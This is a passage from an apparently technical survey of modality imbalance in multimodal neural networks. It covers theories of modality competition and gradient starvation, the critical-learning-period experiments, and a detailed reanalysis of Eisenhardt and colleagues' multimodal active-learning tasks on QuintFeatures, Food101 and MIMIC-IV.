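where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each modality wins. If the voice is insufficient in 1% of clips and wins 70% of the time, and the face is insufficient in 4% and wins 30% of the time, the joint network's error is 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9%. An audio-only network would have an error of 1%. A network that had learned both would fail only when both inputs were insufficient, which is 0.04% of clips if the two are independent.

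A weighted average cannot be smaller than its smallest term, so in this theory joint training never beats the best unimodal network. Real joint networks often do, including on six of the seven datasets Xu and colleagues tested, so the theory underestimates joint training on many tasks. It also assumes one-layer encoders, summed features, small random starting weights and a very large number of classes. Its emphasis on chance does match the duplicated-input experiment of Wu and colleagues, where the favoured copy varied between runs.

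*Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (Tang, Xu et al., 2025) extends the theory to encoders that are first trained separately. The alignments at the start of joint training then depend on how long each encoder has trained. Training the stronger modality first widens the gap. Training the weaker one first doesn't close the gap if done too briefly, and makes the weaker one dominate if done for too long. The network learns both modalities well only if the products Γ·d^(1/(q−2)) for the two modalities are nearly equal when joint training starts.

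Tang and colleagues prove that balanced starts reduce the test error to the order of 1/K², compared with at least the order of 1/K under competition. The size of this gain is unclear because Huang and colleagues prove the 1/K bound only for the losing encoder, not for the joint network. On CREMA-D, Tang and colleagues trained the audio encoder alone for 5 epochs (passes through the data) and the video encoder alone for between 1 and 100. The longer video training raised the final joint accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. The starting state therefore matters a great deal, but the experiment does not isolate competition, since 100 epochs of training would also improve a video encoder with no competing modality.

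The order of updates may matter during training too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Equilibrium Matters*, updated the modalities in turn and found that starting with the weaker one worked better than starting with the stronger one or choosing at random. Their networks pass a memory from each modality to the next, so the advantage may be specific to that design.

*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) proposes a theory other than competition for how a network collapses onto one modality. It starts from polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated features, and from the tendency of deep networks to learn features that vary in only a few independent directions.

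### When the training error runs out

A second encoder can also stop learning simply because the first has already solved the training examples. Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers*, derive this from the gradient of a late-fusion network. The score of class y is an audio part plus a video part, sᵧ = aᵧ + vᵧ. For one training clip, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a video weight w is

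∂L/∂w = −Σ (tᵧ − pᵧ)·∂vᵧ/∂w

The sum runs over the classes, pᵧ is the predicted probability of class y, and tᵧ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The audio affects this gradient only through pᵧ.

If the voice alone brings the probability of the right emotion to 0.99, the factor tᵧ − pᵧ for that emotion is 0.01. A video-only network that starts by guessing among six emotions has a factor of 0.83, which is 83 times larger. So the joint network's video encoder receives almost no gradient, even though the encoder has learned little.

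The joint network that Du and colleagues trained on VGG-Sound reached 99.9% accuracy on the training clips. They then ran a linear probe on each encoder.

| Encoder | Training clips | Test clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video, from the joint network | 34.7% | 15.9% |
| Video, from a video-only network | 99.5% | 23.8% |
| Audio, from the joint network | 88.6% | 43.5% |
| Audio, from an audio-only network | 99.95% | 46.0% |

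The video-only result shows that the same type of encoder can fit the training clips. The joint network's video encoder fit them far less well, as the gradient formula predicts.

Du and colleagues (2023) turn this into a theorem about "modality laziness". They assume that a network learns features one at a time, starting with the one that most often predicts the label, and stops when its training error is zero. Suppose an audio-only network needs four features to reach that point and a video-only network needs six. Under the theorem, a joint network that can draw on both sets learns at most four features in total. Averaging the predictions of the two unimodal networks would use all ten. The extra features aren't needed to fit the training data, but they can help classify a new clip that lacks the easy cues. In the theorem, the average does better on new examples only if the joint network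 has not gained enough from features that require both inputs.

Another experiment in the 2023 paper suggests that the problem can occur without competition between encoders. Du and colleagues trained one linear classifier on the combined features of two frozen unimodal encoders for UCF101, then tested the part of the classifier that belonged to each modality. The optical-flow part scored 52.9%, against 75.0% for the flow-only network, and the colour part scored 68.2%, against 77.1% for the colour-only network. The encoders were identical in both cases, so the shortfall came from the jointly trained classifier. Averaging the two unimodal predictions gave 86.8%, compared with 84.4% for the joint classifier, but on VGG-Sound and Kinetics-400 the joint classifier did better than averaging.

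Huang and colleagues object that an earlier version of the laziness argument ignores the network's architecture and the course of training. The theorem takes the order of learning and the stopping point as given, but in a real network the cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly zero, so the gradient shrinks without disappearing. The account is strongest for large networks that can fit all their training examples.

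Training curves alone cannot confirm that a model neglected a modality during training. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* reports a CMU-MOSI run in which the text loss drops quickly, the audio and video losses stay almost flat, and the joint loss follows the text. The paper interprets this as collapse onto the dominant modality. But in its experiments, adding audio to a text-and-video network raised accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.9%, and audio and video without text reached 54.9% on the three-way task. The flat losses could mean that training neglected audio and video, or that they add little information to the text.

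### Overfitting one modality or underfitting the other

Waiting for a network to learn the second modality is safe only when there is enough data. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks on two inputs of 50 numbers each, using either 700 or 70 examples. With 700 examples, the error on new data closely followed the training loss, and both early and late fusion ended with a lower error than a unimodal network could reach.

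With 70 examples, the network is overparameterized because it has fewer examples than input dimensions. The early-fusion network learned both modalities in one step. Its error on new data fell and then rose, and stopping training at the lowest point gave a network that used both inputs and beat the unimodal one. The late-fusion network learned the first modality and then stayed on the plateau, where its training loss barely changed but its error on new data climbed.

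Regression theory explains much of this rise. During the plateau, the network uses the first modality to fit the part of the answer that comes from the second. Even if the two are unrelated, the best fit with 50 numbers to 70 training examples will by chance account for about 50/70, or 71%, of the variance of that part in those examples. With 700 examples, it would account for only 7%. This chance fit does not carry over to new data.

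If training of the late-fusion network stops when the error on new data is lowest, the network has learned only the first modality, and a temporary unimodal phase becomes a permanent bias. If training continues until the network learns the second modality, it overfits the first, and its error can be higher than that of a unimodal network. The Kinetics networks of Wang and colleagues also overfitted, but the linear experiment does not prove that the cause was the same.

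### Early damage that later training does not repair

Some networks fail to recover even when large errors remain. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) compares this to amblyopia (lazy eye), in which poor vision in one eye during early childhood can cause permanent impairment.

The researchers used two equally useful inputs, the left and right halves of photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each half went through its own early layers of a ResNet-18, and the network then added the two results and processed the sum in shared layers. During the first part of training, they blurred the right half by shrinking it fourfold and enlarging it again. They then trained the network for another 180 epochs on sharp images.

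The longer the blur had lasted, the lower the final accuracy was, and deeper networks suffered more. To find out what had changed inside, Kleinman and colleagues measured how much each unit in the last layer varied when they changed only the left half (V_left) or only the right half (V_right). They combined the two as

(V_left − V_right) / (V_left + V_right)

The result is 1 for a unit that responds only to the left half, −1 for one that responds only to the right, and 0 for one that responds equally to both. After normal training, the values clustered around zero. When one half had been blurred for long enough, the units responded only to the half that had always been sharp. Accuracy fell much less than this change would suggest, because one half of a photograph is usually enough to recognise the object.

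In another experiment, both halves stayed sharp but came from different photographs, and the correct answer was the class of one, chosen at random. After a long period of this "dissociation", units specialised in one half or the other, and few responded to both.

The largest loss came from a task that depends more on combining the inputs. A transformer had to name the action in a video from two of its frames, so the movement between them was informative. Kleinman and colleagues mismatched the frames for a fixed period and varied when that period began. When the mismatch came early in training, final test accuracy dropped by up to 20%. A network that first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of the frames from the visible parts was much less sensitive to the timing.

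Low training error could explain part of the blur result, since a network that already classifies well from the left half gets only a weak training signal to learn from the right half. It explains the result with mismatched frames less well. When the label is chosen at random from the classes of the two frames, a network can give the right class a probability of only about one half, so its loss stays near 0.69. Plenty of error therefore remains when the matching frames return.

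Nonlinearity also appears to matter. In a one-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs, removing an input had no effect on the others. In a two-layer linear network with a shared hidden layer, removing one input at first prevented the network from learning another feature, but it later reached the best solution. The nonlinear networks did not recover, which Kleinman and colleagues attribute to the more complicated loss surface of those networks.

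These experiments show that an early deficit can last, but not that ordinary joint training creates one. The researchers imposed the deficit on equally useful inputs, whereas a network in its unimodal phase receives both inputs intact. Kleinman and colleagues also warn that encoders trained separately may never learn to combine their inputs. Tang and colleagues found that longer separate training helped on CREMA-D, but this does not contradict the warning, because face and voice each indicate the emotion and there may be little to learn from combining them.

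### Whether the more informative modality wins

If the stronger modality always won, leaning on it would at least be a reasonable choice. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, tested this by measuring how far joint training had moved each modality from what it would have learned alone. They trained a unimodal network on each input and recorded its outputs, C. They then trained a linear function f to predict those outputs from the joint network's last features, z. The competition strength is

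d = Σ(C − f(z))² / Σ(C − C̄)²

where C̄ is the average output. A value of 0 means that the joint features contain everything needed to reproduce the unimodal outputs, and a value of 1 means that they are no better than the average.

The table gives their results for ordinary joint training. They blanked inputs to split the joint network's scores into a part for each modality, and the third column gives the accuracy of each part.

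| Dataset and modality | Unimodal network | Modality's part of the joint network | Competition strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, audio | 62.6% | 57.1% | 0.46 |
| CREMA-D, video | 75.9% | 22.7% | 0.76 |
| AV-MNIST, audio | 39.6% | 16.1% | 0.78 |
| AV-MNIST, image | 65.1% | 55.8% | 0.14 |
| UR-Funny, audio | 59.2% | 50.3% | 0.56 |
| UR-Funny, video | 53.2% | 51.5% | 0.11 |
| UR-Funny, text | 63.5% | 49.8% | 0.45 |
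| AVE, audio | 65.0% | 52.6% | 0.62 |
| AVE, video | 64.7% | 50.2% | 0.62 |
| CMU-MOSEI, text | 80.9% | 73.6% | 0.58 |
| CMU-MOSEI, audio | 74.5% | 73.1% | 0.95 |

On AV-MNIST and CMU-MOSEI, the more informative modality suffered less from competition. On CREMA-D, video was more informative but suffered more, and the joint network scored 61.1%, almost 15 points below video alone. On UR-Funny, a humour dataset with two labels, video was the least informative input but had the lowest competition strength. Li and colleagues conclude that their results do not support any correlation between how informative a modality is and how much it suffers from competition.

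Five datasets are too few to rule out such a correlation, and two of the cases are doubtful. The results of Rheude and colleagues suggest that which input is stronger on CREMA-D may depend on how researchers divide the clips. On UR-Funny, the video-only network was barely better than chance, so its low competition strength may mean only that its outputs are easy to reproduce, not that the joint network made good use of the video.

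The measurements also show limits to the competition theory. On AVE, the two modalities had nearly equal competition strengths, so a joint network need not have a clear winner. On AV-MNIST, the network learned from the image first. The competition strength of the audio rose until about the ninth epoch, then began to fall as the audio's accuracy improved. The audio was catching up, but it was still far from its unimodal accuracy at the end of training.

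Li and colleagues found similar patterns with what they call early and late fusion, and suggest that competition may depend more on the task and data than on the fusion method. But their early-fusion networks still have a separate encoder for each modality, so their experiments do not test Zhang and colleagues' prediction that joining the raw inputs removes the unimodal phase.

*SiMO* (2026) makes the more extreme claim that competition between modalities is largely inevitable in ordinary joint training. It describes an object detector for self-driving cars that uses a camera and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The joint network performed worse than one trained on LiDAR alone. The paper argues that the network learns faster from LiDAR because LiDAR records three-dimensional positions directly, while a camera image only implies them. An under-trained camera encoder cannot fully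 explain the result, because a network that ignored the camera and used LiDAR fully would match the LiDAR-only network. The joint network must also have made worse use of the LiDAR, or overfitted.

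## Four divisions of information in one controlled study

The datasets discussed so far differ in size, difficulty and number of classes as well as in how their inputs divide the information about the label, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of that division. In *Mind the Gap: A Framework for Assessing Pitfalls in Multimodal Active Learning*, Eisenhardt, Jeong and Buettner (2026) varied the division and kept the network design almost fixed. Despite its title, the paper is not about the modality gap. They report imbalance in all four of their artificial tasks and conclude that models rely disproportionately on one modality "regardless of the information structure".

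In three of the four tasks, the networks relied mostly on one input, which barely reduced their accuracy on complete examples. In the fourth, they lost a lot of accuracy but relied on both inputs about equally.

### Images, network and labels

Three of the four tasks use QuintFeatures, a set of computer-generated images that extends the shape, texture and colour images of Hermann and Lampinen. Each image shows an object on a background, such as a pink star with a triangle texture on a purple background. Five features vary: the object's shape, colour and texture, and the background's colour and texture. There are ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. To make the images harder, the researchers erase parts of the object with random noise and vary the exact shade of each colour. Each example consists of two images, and each image counts as one modality.

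Each image has its own encoder, a standard convolutional network called EfficientNetB0. Another layer brings the two lists of features to the same length, a transformer combines them, and a linear classifier produces the scores.

The study is about active learning, a way to save on labelling costs. Training starts from a small labelled set. A query method then uses the trained network to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next, and the cycle repeats with a new network. Eisenhardt and colleagues follow the protocol from *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) and run each task at three scales.

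| Task | Low-label regime | Mid-label regime | High-label regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, Share | 50 to 500 labels | 250 to 2,500 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Unique, Synergy | 500 to 5,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 5,000 to 50,000 |

The researchers divided each range into ten equal steps and trained one network per step. They ran every combination of task and query method three times, with different random seeds and different splits between training and validation data. They tested every network on the same test set with the first input only, the second only, and both. They also repeated the artificial tasks with modality dropout, which removes a whole input at random from some training examples.

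The main comparison of the four tasks uses the Random query method, which picks new examples at random. This amounts to ordinary training on growing random samples, so the results also apply outside active learning.

### Reading the scores

The study reports one number per learning curve, the area under it. The printed formula is

AULC = Σ ½ [ACC(i+1) − ACC(i)], for i from 0 to N − 1

where ACC(i) is the balanced accuracy at step i (the average of the accuracies on each class) and ACC(0) = 0. With a minus sign, all the intermediate terms cancel. What remains is half the final accuracy, which can never exceed 0.5, yet the published scores go up to 8.93. The trapezoid rule for an area needs a plus:

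AULC = Σ ½ [ACC(i+1) + ACC(i)]

The published scores fit a sum over only the nine intervals between the ten trained networks, without a tenth step from the artificial point ACC(0) = 0. In a ten-class task, a network that always guessed would score 0.90 over nine intervals and 0.95 over ten. The published scores go down to 0.90 and often lie between 0.91 and 0.94. The lowest scores in a two-class task in the study, 4.60, also fit nine intervals, since they imply an average accuracy of 51%. With the tenth step, the average would be 48%, which is below chance.

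Dividing a score by nine therefore gives the average accuracy over the learning curve, with the first and last networks weighted half as much as the others. This average is lower than the accuracy at the end of the curve.

In Unique and Synergy, each label pairs one of ten shapes with one of ten textures, giving 100 classes. (The paper calls this a "power-set", but it means all the pairs.) An input that reveals only one feature allows at most 10% accuracy, and the researchers multiplied the scores of such inputs by ten. The table gives the published scores for the high-label regime, with the true average accuracy in brackets.

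| Task | Modality dropout | First input only | Both inputs | Second input only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing (rare, frequent) | No | 0.97 (10.8%) | 7.94 (88.2%) | 7.96 (88.4%) |
| | Yes | 1.01 (11.2%) | 7.94 (88.2%) | 7.95 (88.3%) |
| Share (photograph, digit) | No | 4.23 (47.0%) | 8.91 (99.0%) | 8.82 (98.0%) |
| | Yes | 5.10 (56.7%) | 8.91 (99.0%) | 8.81 (97.9%) |
| Unique (complete, partial) | No | 8.45 (93.9%) | 8.51 (94.6%) | 1.76 (2.0%) |
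| | Yes | 8.45 (93.9%) | 8.62 (95.8%) | 6.40 (7.1%) |
| Synergy (texture, shape) | No | 8.88 (9.9%) | 6.55 (72.8%) | 6.60 (7.3%) |
| | Yes | 8.86 (9.8%) | 2.49 (27.7%) | 2.54 (2.8%) |

Most scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.24. The exceptions were the partial input in Unique and the shape input and joint score in Synergy, whose standard deviations were between 0.96 and 1.58.

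The next table shows how much the networks trained without dropout relied on each input, in percentage points, calculated from the brackets.

| Task | Drop without the first input | Drop without the second input |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | −0.2 | 77.4 |
| Share | 1.0 | 52.0 |
| Unique | 92.6 | 0.7 |
| Synergy | 65.4 | 62.9 |

### Missing: a rare image and a frequent one

In the Missing task, both images show the same shape, and the label is that shape. The first image is missing from 90% of the examples and the second from 10%. When both would be missing, the researchers kept one at random. If the images go missing independently, 9% of the examples contain both images, 85.5% only the second and 5.5% only the first. Of 10,000 examples, about 1,450 would include the first image and 9,450 the second.

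When both images are present, either is enough to name the shape, so a network loses nothing by using only the frequent one. The networks did this, scoring 88% with or without the rare image. With only the rare image, they scored 11%, barely better than guessing. The paper's summary says that modality dropout reduces imbalance in every task except Synergy, but here it raised the rare image's score only from 0.97 to 1.01, because about 91% of the training examples already lacked one image.

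A network that sometimes receives only the rare image should be able to use it, so 11% is a weakness even though the joint accuracy is unaffected. Part of the cause is a lack of data. Results for the frequent image give a rough idea of how much this contributed, since both images come from the same generator and pass through the same type of encoder. In the mid-label regime, about 240 to 2,400 labelled examples contain the frequent image, and the networks averaged 61% from it alone. In the low-label regime, with about 50 to 500 such examples, they stayed at chance. The rare image appears in about 145 to 1,450 examples in the high-label regime, which is between the two. A network trained on the rare images alone would therefore probably have learned something by the end of the curve. This suggests that the joint network's encoder for them was under-trained as well as short of data.

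Choosing different examples to label helped far more than dropout. The Entropy method labels the examples for which the network's predicted probabilities are most evenly spread. In the high-label regime, it raised the rare image's score from 1.01 to 5.45, or from 11% to 61%, in networks trained with dropout. Without dropout, the score reached 4.93. This is probably because a network that has not learned to use the rare image makes its least certain predictions when that image is the only input, so Entropy picks those examples. The images were therefore learnable, but the random sample had contained too few of them.

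Accuracy on the frequent image alone, however, fell from 88% to 83%, and the joint score rose only from 7.94 to 8.06, which is within the variation between runs. If test examples lost their images as often as the training examples did, Random would average 84.1% and Entropy 82.5%, because the small loss on the common case outweighs the large gain on the rare one. Entropy does better on average only if more than about 9% of the single-image test examples contain the rare image. Whether the more balanced network is better therefore depends on how often the frequent image is missing in use.

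### Share: an easy image next to a hard one

The features of QuintFeatures are of similar difficulty, so Eisenhardt and colleagues built the Share task from two other datasets. The first input is a CIFAR-10 photograph and the second is an MNIST handwritten digit. Each class of photograph always comes with the same digit, so dogs, for example, might always appear with a 5. Either input alone determines the label, so all the information is redundant.

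The networks averaged 99% with both inputs and 98% with the digit alone, so relying on the digit was reasonable. With the photograph alone they averaged 47%, or 57% when trained with dropout.

Photographs are much harder to classify than digits, and neither the main text nor the appendix reports a network trained on the photographs alone. The study therefore does not show whether the encoder was under-trained or the input was difficult. Lüth and colleagues provide an approximate substitute. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 alone with the same numbers of labels, chosen at random, and the same number of epochs, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Both studies also used strong image augmentation.

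| Labels | Photographs alone (Lüth and colleagues) | Joint network with dropout, photograph only | Joint network without dropout, photograph only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 500 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 36.9% |
| 250 to 2,500 | 73.1% | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 85.3% | 56.7% | 47.0% |

The gap between the second and third columns grows from 7 points to 29 as labels are added, as one would expect if the digit quickly solves the task and leaves little error for the photograph encoder to learn from. But Lüth and colleagues used a different encoder, a ResNet-18, and EfficientNetB0 was designed for images about seven times as wide as CIFAR-10's. An EfficientNetB0 trained on the photographs alone might also have fallen behind.

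The effect of dropout is evidence that does not depend on the comparison. In the high-label regime, with the same encoder and number of labels, dropout raised accuracy on the photograph by about ten points and left accuracy on the digit unchanged. At least that much of the shortfall therefore came from how the network trained rather than the difficulty of the photographs.

The encoder may not account for all ten of those points, because dropout also teaches the fusion layers and the classifier to work without the digit. How a network combines its inputs can greatly affect its performance when one is missing. On one dataset that Sui and colleagues tested, a network that fused text and image by cross-attention scored 10.8 F1 points below a text-only network when its image was missing. For a network that concatenated the features, the difference was 0.03 points. The transformer of Eisenhardt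 and colleagues also fuses by attention, and a probe on its photograph encoder would have shown how much that encoder had learned.

### Unique: a complete image and a partial one

In the Unique task, the two images again show the same shape, but the label combines that shape with the texture of the first image. This is a larger version of the partial-and-complete task. Half of the label's 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) are redundant, and half are unique to the first image.

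A perfect predictor can therefore ignore the second image, and the networks nearly did. Removing it lowered the score by 0.7 points. Removing the first image lowered the score by 93 points, about 85 of which were unavoidable because no network can score more than 10% without the texture. The networks' reliance on the first image is not disproportionate, since only that image contains the whole answer.

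The test of the second image alone does reveal a weakness. Without dropout, the networks scored 2.0%, where guessing gives 1%. The limit is 10%, because a network with no information about the texture names it correctly one time in ten. A score of 2.0% therefore corresponds to recognising the shape about 20% of the time, against 10% by chance. With dropout, the networks recognised the shape 71% of the time.

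Difficulty cannot explain the 20% score from the second image alone, though it might explain the result in Share. The second image shows the same shapes as the first, with the same kind of noise, and the same networks named both the shape and the texture correctly from the first image alone 94% of the time. The poor score comes from the second encoder or from layers that never learned to use it alone. No one probed the encoder, so the study does not establish which. Of the four tasks, this one still gives the clearest evidence that joint training left an equally readable image largely unused.

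Dropout raised the joint score from 8.51 to 8.62, or by about 1.2 points, only slightly more than the variation between runs. Any real gain probably arises because noise erases parts of the objects. If it hides most of a star in the first image, the second image may still show the star and so add a little information.

### Synergy: two complementary parts

In the Synergy task, the label consists of the texture of the first image and the shape of the second. Each image alone determines half of the label and gives no information about the other half. Each therefore has 3.3 bits of unique information, and there is no synergy in Bertschinger's sense, so the task's name is misleading under the definitions used here. With the XOR label in *SynIB* (2026), by contrast, neither input is informative alone.

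Eisenhardt and colleagues take their types of information from Dufumier, Castillo-Navarro and colleagues (2024), but use a different label to test for synergy. In *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?*, Dufumier, Castillo-Navarro and colleagues paired each of ten textures with a colour, such as stripes with red. The network had to decide whether the texture of one image and the colour of the other were a listed pair, with chance at 50%. It therefore had to check whether the two features belonged together, as well as identify them. In the newer task, the network only has to name the two features separately.

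The scores for this task look as if the network leaned on the texture image. The texture image alone scored 8.88 and the shape image alone scored 6.60, while the joint score of 6.55 matched the weaker input. Eisenhardt and colleagues point out that in the other tasks the joint score had followed the stronger input.

The match follows from the label. A joint answer is correct only if both the texture and the shape are right, so the joint accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy on the weaker part. If mistakes on the two parts are independent, then

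P(pair correct) = P(texture correct) × P(shape correct)

The scaled scores are 98.7% for texture and 73.3% for shape. Their product is 72.4%, and the networks reached 72.8%. With dropout, the scores are 98.4% and 28.2%, their product is 27.8%, and the networks reached 27.7%. A joint network that processes each image separately and outputs both results would produce this pattern.

The network could not do the task from the texture image alone. The 8.88 is on the scale that the researchers multiplied by ten, and the true accuracy is 9.9%. Removing the shape image lowered accuracy by 63 points, and removing the texture image lowered it by 65. By the definition of reliance used for the other tasks, the network relied on both inputs almost equally, as the task required.

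In Synergy, the network recognised shapes badly. Its average of 73% is low for these images. In Unique, the networks recognised the shape in the first image at least 94% of the time, with the same learning rate and the same number of labels and epochs. In Missing, they recognised it 88% of the time from the frequent image, with a fifth as many labels. If accuracy on the shape image in Synergy had reached 94%, the joint accuracy would have been about 93% instead of 73%.

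These comparisons are indirect. In Unique, the label also named the texture of the same object, which may help a network trace the object's outline. Missing had only ten classes and used stronger image augmentation. The shape score also varied a good deal between runs. Still, the score fell about 20 points short on a feature that similar networks learned well elsewhere, so the shape encoder was probably under-trained. In this task, that shortfall directly lowers the joint accuracy.

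It is also harder to explain by the training loss becoming too small to teach the shape encoder. Once a network has learned the texture, it still has ten equally likely shapes to choose from, so its loss cannot fall below ln 10, about 2.3, without the shape image. That leaves a strong training signal for the shape encoder. The exception would be a network that memorised the training labels from irrelevant details of the texture image, much as the linear networks of Zhang and colleagues did with few examples.

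### Why modality dropout made Synergy worse

The joint score in Synergy fell from 6.55 to 2.49 with modality dropout. Each score rests on three runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the joint score was lower with dropout for all seven query methods in all three label regimes. This loss is far larger than dropout usually causes. In *AffectVerse* (2026), a model that recognises emotions from several inputs, 30% dropout lowered performance on complete inputs by 1.95% and reduced the gap between complete and incomplete inputs from 5.12% to 0.66%.

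Dropout stopped the Synergy networks from learning shapes. Their accuracy on texture did not change, but their score on the shape image alone fell from 6.60 to 2.54, and the joint score fell with it. Dropout could also have left too few complete pairs. Ma and Narayanan conclude that training on single inputs helps a network that will later receive pairs only if it has also seen enough pairs in training. But a shortage of pairs should leave the network able to read each image alone and unable to combine them, which does not match the drop in the shape score.

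The label may be part of the reason. When dropout removes the texture image, the label still includes a texture, which the network can only guess. The gradient that reaches the shape encoder then contains noise from the texture half of the label, which the shape image cannot predict. When dropout removes the shape image, the shape encoder receives no gradient. Both effects slow learning, and the networks trained for only 60 epochs with or without dropout. They still learned texture, which was the easier feature for them here.

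Noisy labels cannot be the full explanation, however. The second image in Unique also shows only the shape, while the label names both shape and texture, yet dropout there raised shape recognition from 20% to 71%. The difference may come from what the later layers have already learned. In Unique, the first image also shows the shape and trains the later layers to separate the 100 labels by shape, so the second encoder only has to produce features that fit those layers. In Synergy, no other input trains the later layers on shape.

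The variation between runs is consistent with learning that is slow and sometimes fails. With dropout and the KCG query method, the joint score in the high-label regime averaged 4.77 with a standard deviation of 3.64, which for three runs means that the best and worst were at least 70 percentage points apart. Some networks evidently learned shapes well while others hardly learned them. The ones that failed may have been in a long unimodal phase, which could be tested by training them for longer.

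Another possibility is that the training settings did not suit dropout. The researchers chose the learning rate, weight decay and augmentation by a search on the starting set, and they list one combination for each task and label regime. That combination may not be best both with and without dropout, and the learning rate they chose for Synergy was the highest of the three they tried. The paper does not give the dropout rate, so it is unclear how many complete pairs remained.

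### Choosing which examples to label

Better query methods might in principle correct an imbalance by selecting examples for labelling that would help the weaker encoder. Eisenhardt and colleagues compared Random with four methods designed for a single input and two designed for several. Entropy and BALD pick uncertain examples. KCG picks examples that cover the unlabelled data as evenly as possible. BADGE combines both aims by clustering the gradients that the examples would produce. BMMAL weights BADGE by how much each modality contributes. GRACE also builds on BADGE, and shifts between informative, representative and easy examples as training proceeds.

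Apart from the effect of Entropy and a few other methods in the Missing task, none of them consistently helped the weaker input:

- In Missing, BALD raised the rare image's score to 3.79 in the high-label regime. KCG raised it to 4.99 in the mid-label regime, yet left it at 1.03 in the high-label regime, where Random scored 1.01.
- In Share, Random gave the best photograph score in the mid-label and high-label regimes and tied for the best in the low-label regime.
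- In Unique, GRACE and KCG gave the best partial-input scores with few labels. In the high-label regime, Random led with 6.40.
- In Synergy, run without dropout, all six other methods beat Random in the high-label regime, with joint scores from 7.04 to 7.89 against 6.55. The standard deviations, from 0.85 to 2.14, were too large to rank the six.

The study also adds up each method's rank on the weaker input across the four tasks. KCG came first in the low-label and mid-label regimes. In the high-label regime, BALD came first, KCG next to last and Entropy last, although Entropy had produced by far the largest improvement on the rare image. Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so Entropy's low ranks in Share, Unique and Synergy outweighed that improvement. In the low-label regime, the ranks for Missing are mostly noise, since every method scored between 0.97 and 1.19 on the rare image,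 close to chance.

The two multimodal methods did no better overall than the others. This negative result is useful for active learning, but it is limited evidence about whether the networks were at fault. In Share and Unique, joint accuracy was already about as high as the task allowed, so a better query method could improve little except accuracy when an input is missing.

### Recipes and hospital records

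Eisenhardt and colleagues then checked two real datasets, using modality dropout on both because it had helped in preliminary experiments. Food101 contains about 100,000 recipe texts and web images in 101 food categories. The second task is to predict whether a patient will die within a year of admission, from 50 blood measurements and an electrocardiogram (ECG) in the MIMIC-IV hospital records.

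With Random in the high-label regime, the Food101 networks averaged 15% using the image alone, 56% using the text alone and 61% using both. This curve has five trainings, so its score is divided by four instead of nine. The MIMIC-IV networks averaged 58% using the ECG alone, 74.0% using the blood measurements alone and 74.1% using both, where chance is 50%. Random was again competitive with the other methods in most MIMIC-IV settings.

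The researchers interpret both results as the pattern of the Share task, in which the joint score follows the stronger input. Food101 fits this pattern only loosely, because adding the image to the text raised the score by 5 to 7 points across the three label regimes. The network therefore used the image, even though it performed poorly on the image alone. The text may also have had an advantage from pre-training, because the paper links its text encoder to a published pre-trained model and mentions no pre-training for the image encoder.

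On MIMIC-IV, the ECG added nothing measurable. This could mean that an ECG holds no information about death within a year beyond what the blood measurements show, or that it holds some that the network failed to learn. The Share task was designed so that each input determines the label, but few would expect an ECG to determine whether a patient survives a year. The study does not include an ECG-only network, which would show how much this encoder could have learned from the ECG.

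### Which imbalance each task shows

The researchers note that all their experiments use two inputs and late fusion, and that other designs might behave differently. The table compares what each task required with what the networks of this design did, using the high-label results with Random. Bits refer to the label's information when both inputs are present and legible.

| Task | Information terms | What an ideal predictor needs | What the networks did | Imbalance shown |
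|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | R = 3.3 bits | Either image, or whichever one is present | 88% with both images or the frequent one, 11% with the rare one | Unequal reliance, harmless when the frequent image is present. The rare image's encoder was short of data and probably under-trained. |
| Share | R = 3.3 bits | Either input | 99% with both, 98% with the digit, 47% with the photograph (57% with dropout) | Unequal reliance, harmless. Some under-training is likely, but the photograph's difficulty is mixed in with it. |
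| Unique | R = 3.3 bits, U₁ = 3.3 bits | The first image only | 95% with both, 94% with the first image. Shape recognised from the second about 20% of the time (71% with dropout) | Unequal reliance, which is optimal. The second image's encoder, or the layers that read it, were under-trained. |
| Synergy | U₁ = 3.3 bits, U₂ = 3.3 bits | Both images | Texture recognised 99% of the time, shape 73%, the pair 73% (28% with dropout) | Nearly equal reliance. The shape encoder was probably under-trained, and joint accuracy was lost. |

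## When one modality is often missing

In the 90%/10% experiment of Eisenhardt and colleagues, both images were equally easy to read, but the networks learned almost nothing from the rare one until a query method picked more examples of it. Unequal availability can therefore cause imbalance between equally informative inputs. *MuteBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical sensor recordings, argues that missing modalities worsen the imbalances that training already produces rather than creating an entirely new problem.

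### A count of examples and updates

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 clips for the emotion task, with audio present in 90% and video in 10%, independently of each other. Then 8,100 clips have only audio, 900 have both, 100 have only video and 900 have neither. Once the researcher drops the empty clips, each pass through the data gives the audio encoder 9,000 examples and the video encoder 1,000.

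For this part of the effect, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *BALM* that a modality's expected gradient is proportional to 1 − r, where r is its missing rate. The proof assumes that each modality has its own prediction loss and is missing for reasons unrelated to the label. The factor 1 − r is nine times as large for audio (0.9) as for video (0.1).

The rule understates the difference in a joint network, where both modalities share one loss. Of the 1,000 clips with video, 900 also have audio. Once the network gives the right emotion a probability of 0.99 from the voice, the error on each of those 900 clips is about 0.01. The 100 video-only clips still have the full error of 0.83, from guessing among six emotions. The joint network then has a total error of 900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.83 = 92 to learn from, whereas a video-only network starting on the same 1,000 clips would have 833.

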